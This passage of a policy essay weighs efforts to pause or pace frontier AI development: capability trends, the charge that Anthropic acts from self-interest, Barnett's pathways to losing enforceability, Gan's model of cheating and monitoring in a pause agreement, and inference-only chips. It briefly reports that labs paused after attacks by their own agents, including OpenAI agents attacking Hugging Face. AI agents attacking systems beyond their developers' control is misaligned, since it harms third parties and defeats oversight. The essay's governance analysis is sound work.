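| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for an uncertain time, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Google's releases, and two new OpenAI models by late November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

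Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, shows no slowdown up to September 2026. The table gives the scores of four leading models and the average yearly gain from each to the next.

| Model | Released | Score | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

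The exact rates depend on the models compared. Epoch's own estimate for the best models since September 2024 is 14 points a year. By either measure, the frontier advanced faster after the 2023 letter than its signatories wanted.

Two other measures also show acceleration. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's perplexity curve accelerated steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to earlier research and investment in compute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the acceleration came from AI.

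By these measures, the earlier attempts did not slow the field enough to offset everything that sped it up. Those attempts may still have had some effect, since progress might have been faster without them. It is too early to tell much from these measures about the pauses in autumn 2026, because GPT-6 Astra was already finished by then and a model whose pretraining begins in January 2027 will take months more to reach customers. Even if Anthropic's six-week pause delayed the whole frontier, it would lower Epoch's index by only about 1.6 points at the current rate.

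A delay at one company need not delay the frontier for long. Suppose three companies take turns releasing the best model, one every two months. If one company releases its model six weeks late, the next company's on-time release about two weeks later puts the frontier back on schedule. The delay would last longer only if the other companies also waited or needed the delayed company's work.

In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows, the others feel less pressure and slow a little too. It is too early to tell whether this happened in late 2026. Google kept releasing models that autumn, but it had probably begun them long before. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. The release is compatible with his proposal, which concerns how companies build future models, so release dates are a poor guide to whether a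 company has begun to slow down.

Spending had not fallen either. The large technology companies raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, more than any company had before in going public. A company that has just raised this much can easily afford to start one training run six weeks late. But its investors expect it to build more capable models eventually, which may make a longer delay harder.

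### The charge of self-interest

Critics have accused Anthropic of using safety to gain an advantage since well before these essays. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that he thought Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern.

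Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all companies equally tends to keep the leader in front. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development when Musk endorsed Amodei's argument.

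After the second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that only rich incumbents could afford to comply, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most small firms but burden a newcomer just as it began to catch up.

The delay itself is harder to explain as a way to hold back competitors, because it slowed only Anthropic and gave rivals a chance to gain ground. Anthropic may still have benefited in other ways. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not very worried about the delay, though they may have been reacting to something else in the essay. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with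 its own.

Amodei replies more broadly that a company can raise standards by competing on safety, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for this. But Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets. Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

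A self-interested proposal can still slow development if it becomes law. Britain's bans on exporting machinery also served private interests, but they failed mainly because people could evade them. The effect of Amodei's proposals would depend less on whether Anthropic gained than on whether its rivals had to comply and inspectors could tell if they did. Because of the conflict of interest, Karpf argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Amodei largely agrees, writing that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

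## Whether restraint of AI becomes harder with time

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop some of their own training quickly because they controlled the computers. A government that wanted every developer to stop would first have to find the computers. Finding them is still feasible because a few companies make the chips and most of the computing power is in large data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett asks how governments might lose this ability before they decide to use it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

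### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett assumes rules based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by Aaron Scher and others. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the limit less effective. Each state would check that the others were complying. People could keep using existing models.

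The rules focus on training because it is much easier to police than inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett describes 15 developments that could defeat these rules and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

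| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips, losing track of new production | Evasion of monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms, new kinds of AI | Training spread over many sites, failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one, releasing one, releasing one that can run without people | | |
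| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it, geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, and these three are also the main obstacles to restraint today. A new government, for example, could drop its objection to inspections within months. The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Dependence on AI, the pathway closest to what Hughes meant by momentum, is in the middle column.

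These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no probabilities or dates. He thinks nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare early. They would track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks with rivals. These steps would not halt AI development, but they would make Collingridge's dilemma less severe, since a government can count chips without knowing whether AI will prove too dangerous.

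### How algorithmic progress weakens a limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor a, and the chips and training time stay the same, a model that needs N₀ chips today will need only N chips after t years:

t = ln(N₀/N) / ln a

Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips to train today.

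| Chips needed | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

The estimates differ so much mainly because researchers measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a language model to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of a 60-fold fall each year is for the compute that later models need to match benchmark scores that leading models have already reached. Developers who are catching up can use better data, copy proven methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so the compute they need falls faster.

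The lower estimates are probably the better guide for a ban on models that nobody has trained yet, because there would be no stronger model to learn from. If one developer broke the ban, others might catch up at the faster rate. Progress could also slow during a ban, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Barnett still thinks governments would have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

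*Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police. If inspectors could reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips or more, the ban in this example would last 4.2 years at the slowest rate and 1.1 years at the fastest. Being able to find clusters of 100 chips would add 2.1 years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. It would also bring many more universities and small firms under inspection.

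### An agreement with less time to respond

Growing stocks of chips can also weaken an agreement that everyone is keeping. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop capability research but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower overtakes it.

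The follower would need 12 months from the start of the pause to catch up, twice its original lag. Gan assumes that much of the follower's earlier progress came from the leader's ideas, and that it has fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a similar ratio. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

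Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to use. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months after two years, although the gap in capability would not have changed. *AI breakout time* applies a similar idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

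In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate, 1 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country that is caught in time gets 1, because the race resumes. If p is the probability of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than 2.5 when p is above about 32 per cent. Reaching that probability takes more monitoring as the time to respond gets shorter. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is how much more it gets from cooperating than from racing. At the price Gan assumes for monitoring, cooperation needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, and after month 18.9 the countries no longer have that long.

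| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

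These dates are only illustrative. Gan says he had no evidence for some of the values behind the payoffs. When he uses the much higher risks of his takeoff scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart it. A 32 per cent chance of detection may also be too low for a cautious government, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time.

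The direction is more reliable than the dates. If both countries' capabilities are frozen while their compute grows, a country that cheats later will advance faster. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so it would probably need cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or slower growth in compute.

Timing also matters when only one country slows down. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader adopts a risk ceiling, which slows it mainly near the end, the probability rises to 97 per cent because the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. If the leader instead spends 5 per cent of its compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety throughout, the probability falls to 41 per cent, assuming that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, it is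 86 per cent.

### Ten years without new training chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would stop the growth of compute for training. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which would restrict the operations that training needs and could be designed to run only approved models. The pause might last ten years.

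Governments would register and monitor the existing chips, and phase them out as replacements arrived. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, so a violator would have to hide a very large operation. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference as a simpler stopgap. This could begin sooner because it needs no new chips. But companies could resume training as soon as the rule ended, whereas after a hardwired pause they would first have to obtain suitable chips.

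Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that countries would keep the economic benefits of inference during a pause. Some chips could have one approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but they are a poor investment while new models quickly replace old ones, so a pause would make them more attractive.

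Investors who are counting on better models would probably lose the most. On the first trading day after Amodei called in September for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Analysts told the newspaper that customers could keep using current models during a pause, and one expected no material slowdown in growth. But they were discussing a much milder proposal than ten years without a new frontier model.

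Inference-only chips are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and expects them to take one to four years. Some of today's inference chips could probably also train models, so designers would have to make new ones much worse at training. Fithian and his co-authors add that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that political leaders may lack the patience to sustain it.

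A ban on training also doesn't stop existing models from becoming more capable. A model can improve when it has more compute to work on a problem, or when developers connect it to tools (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Laboratories may also use inference as part of training (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). If so, inference-only chips could do some of the work that the ban is meant to prevent.

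Algorithmic progress is probably the greatest threat to a pause of this length. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to train a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, so a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take two. The number would stay above 1,000 for the whole decade only if efficiency grew by less than 58 per cent a year. The proposal acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on this rate. It also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could openly use training-capable chips, but discoveries made there could shorten the pause.

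### Growing dependence

Holliday thinks the hardest part of restraining AI may be finding the political will. Barnett expects that to get harder as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. But a pause in training would mainly hurt investors and chipmakers, who depend on further progress, because people who use AI depend on models that already exist. If inspectors could not reliably distinguish training from inference, governments might have to switch off the chips used for both, which would hurt users too.

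*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on both by striking, leaving or refusing to cooperate. If AI does most of the work and provides most of the revenue, governments and companies lose less by ignoring people.

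People could lose the power to restrain AI without any AI system seizing it. A firm replaces an employee because the software is cheaper, and a ministry does the same because it is faster. Firms that refuse may lose business to those that don't. The firms that gain can then use their wealth to influence laws in ways that may encourage further replacement. Voters might eventually want to restrain AI but no longer have enough power to insist on it. Unlike the dependence in the passage that Joy quoted, this loss of power could happen even if people could survive without the machines.

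This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its strength. Retired people in democracies keep their votes and pensions, so people's political power doesn't depend only on their labour. The process also hadn't gone far by mid-2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that American unemployment was 4.3 per cent in June.

Public support for restraint could also grow with time. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse may turn people against AI, and Holliday thinks that damage to critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. The laboratories' pauses in the summer of 2026 followed attacks by their own agents. Governments may therefore become more willing to act just as cheaper training makes a ban harder to enforce. Monitoring technology should also improve, but it is uncertain whether this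 can make up for cheaper training.

### The case against early restraint

If governments restrain AI too early, people may lose new medicines and cheaper services in return for protection from a danger that never appears. The Internet Governance Project points out that the 2023 letter warned of catastrophe and that humanity has survived the three years since. Its article appeared about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was not a catastrophe, but it showed that developers could lose control of their systems. The safety of earlier models is weak evidence that much more capable ones will be safe.

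The loss from a pause also depends on how much people can still gain from existing models. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current AI could support years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres to run it. The argument is most convincing for hospitals, schools and offices that have barely begun to use AI. Scientists who need a more capable model would lose out sooner, and the total loss would grow the longer the pause lasted.

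Another objection is that restraint concentrates power. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might abuse its authority or refuse to end the pause. Companies that already have frontier models would face no new competitors. Fithian and his co-authors warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" and propose regulating their market power.

Delay may make enforcement more intrusive. While training needs 100,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres. If it later needed only 100, they would have to search far more premises and might have to monitor what people do with ordinary computers. If people who fear an intrusive enforcement agency expect governments to impose restraint either early or late, they therefore have more reason to oppose late restraint.

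The third objection is that AI could advance suddenly when the limits end. If chips accumulate during a pause, developers could use them all at once afterwards, leaving society little time to adapt. Gan notes that Bostrom and the AI Futures Project have raised this problem, and examines it in his model of a single laboratory.

If progress is faster after a pause, people spend less time exposed to each later model, but they spend the pause itself exposed to the laboratory's existing model. Gan finds that an early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the existing model is still relatively safe. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of the takeoff raises the probability. These results assume that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubled the danger, an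 early pause could also raise the probability of catastrophe.

A hardwired pause would reduce the problem, because developers would have few training chips left when it ended. They could still use any better algorithms that researchers had found, so governments might have to lift the limits gradually.

Some people who doubt the case for slowing AI still want governments to prepare for it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, partly because governments may regulate badly. Yet, like Barnett, they recommend more transparency, better verification technology and diplomacy. Preparation can also have side effects. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would make chips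 easier to track but give those companies more power over everyone else.
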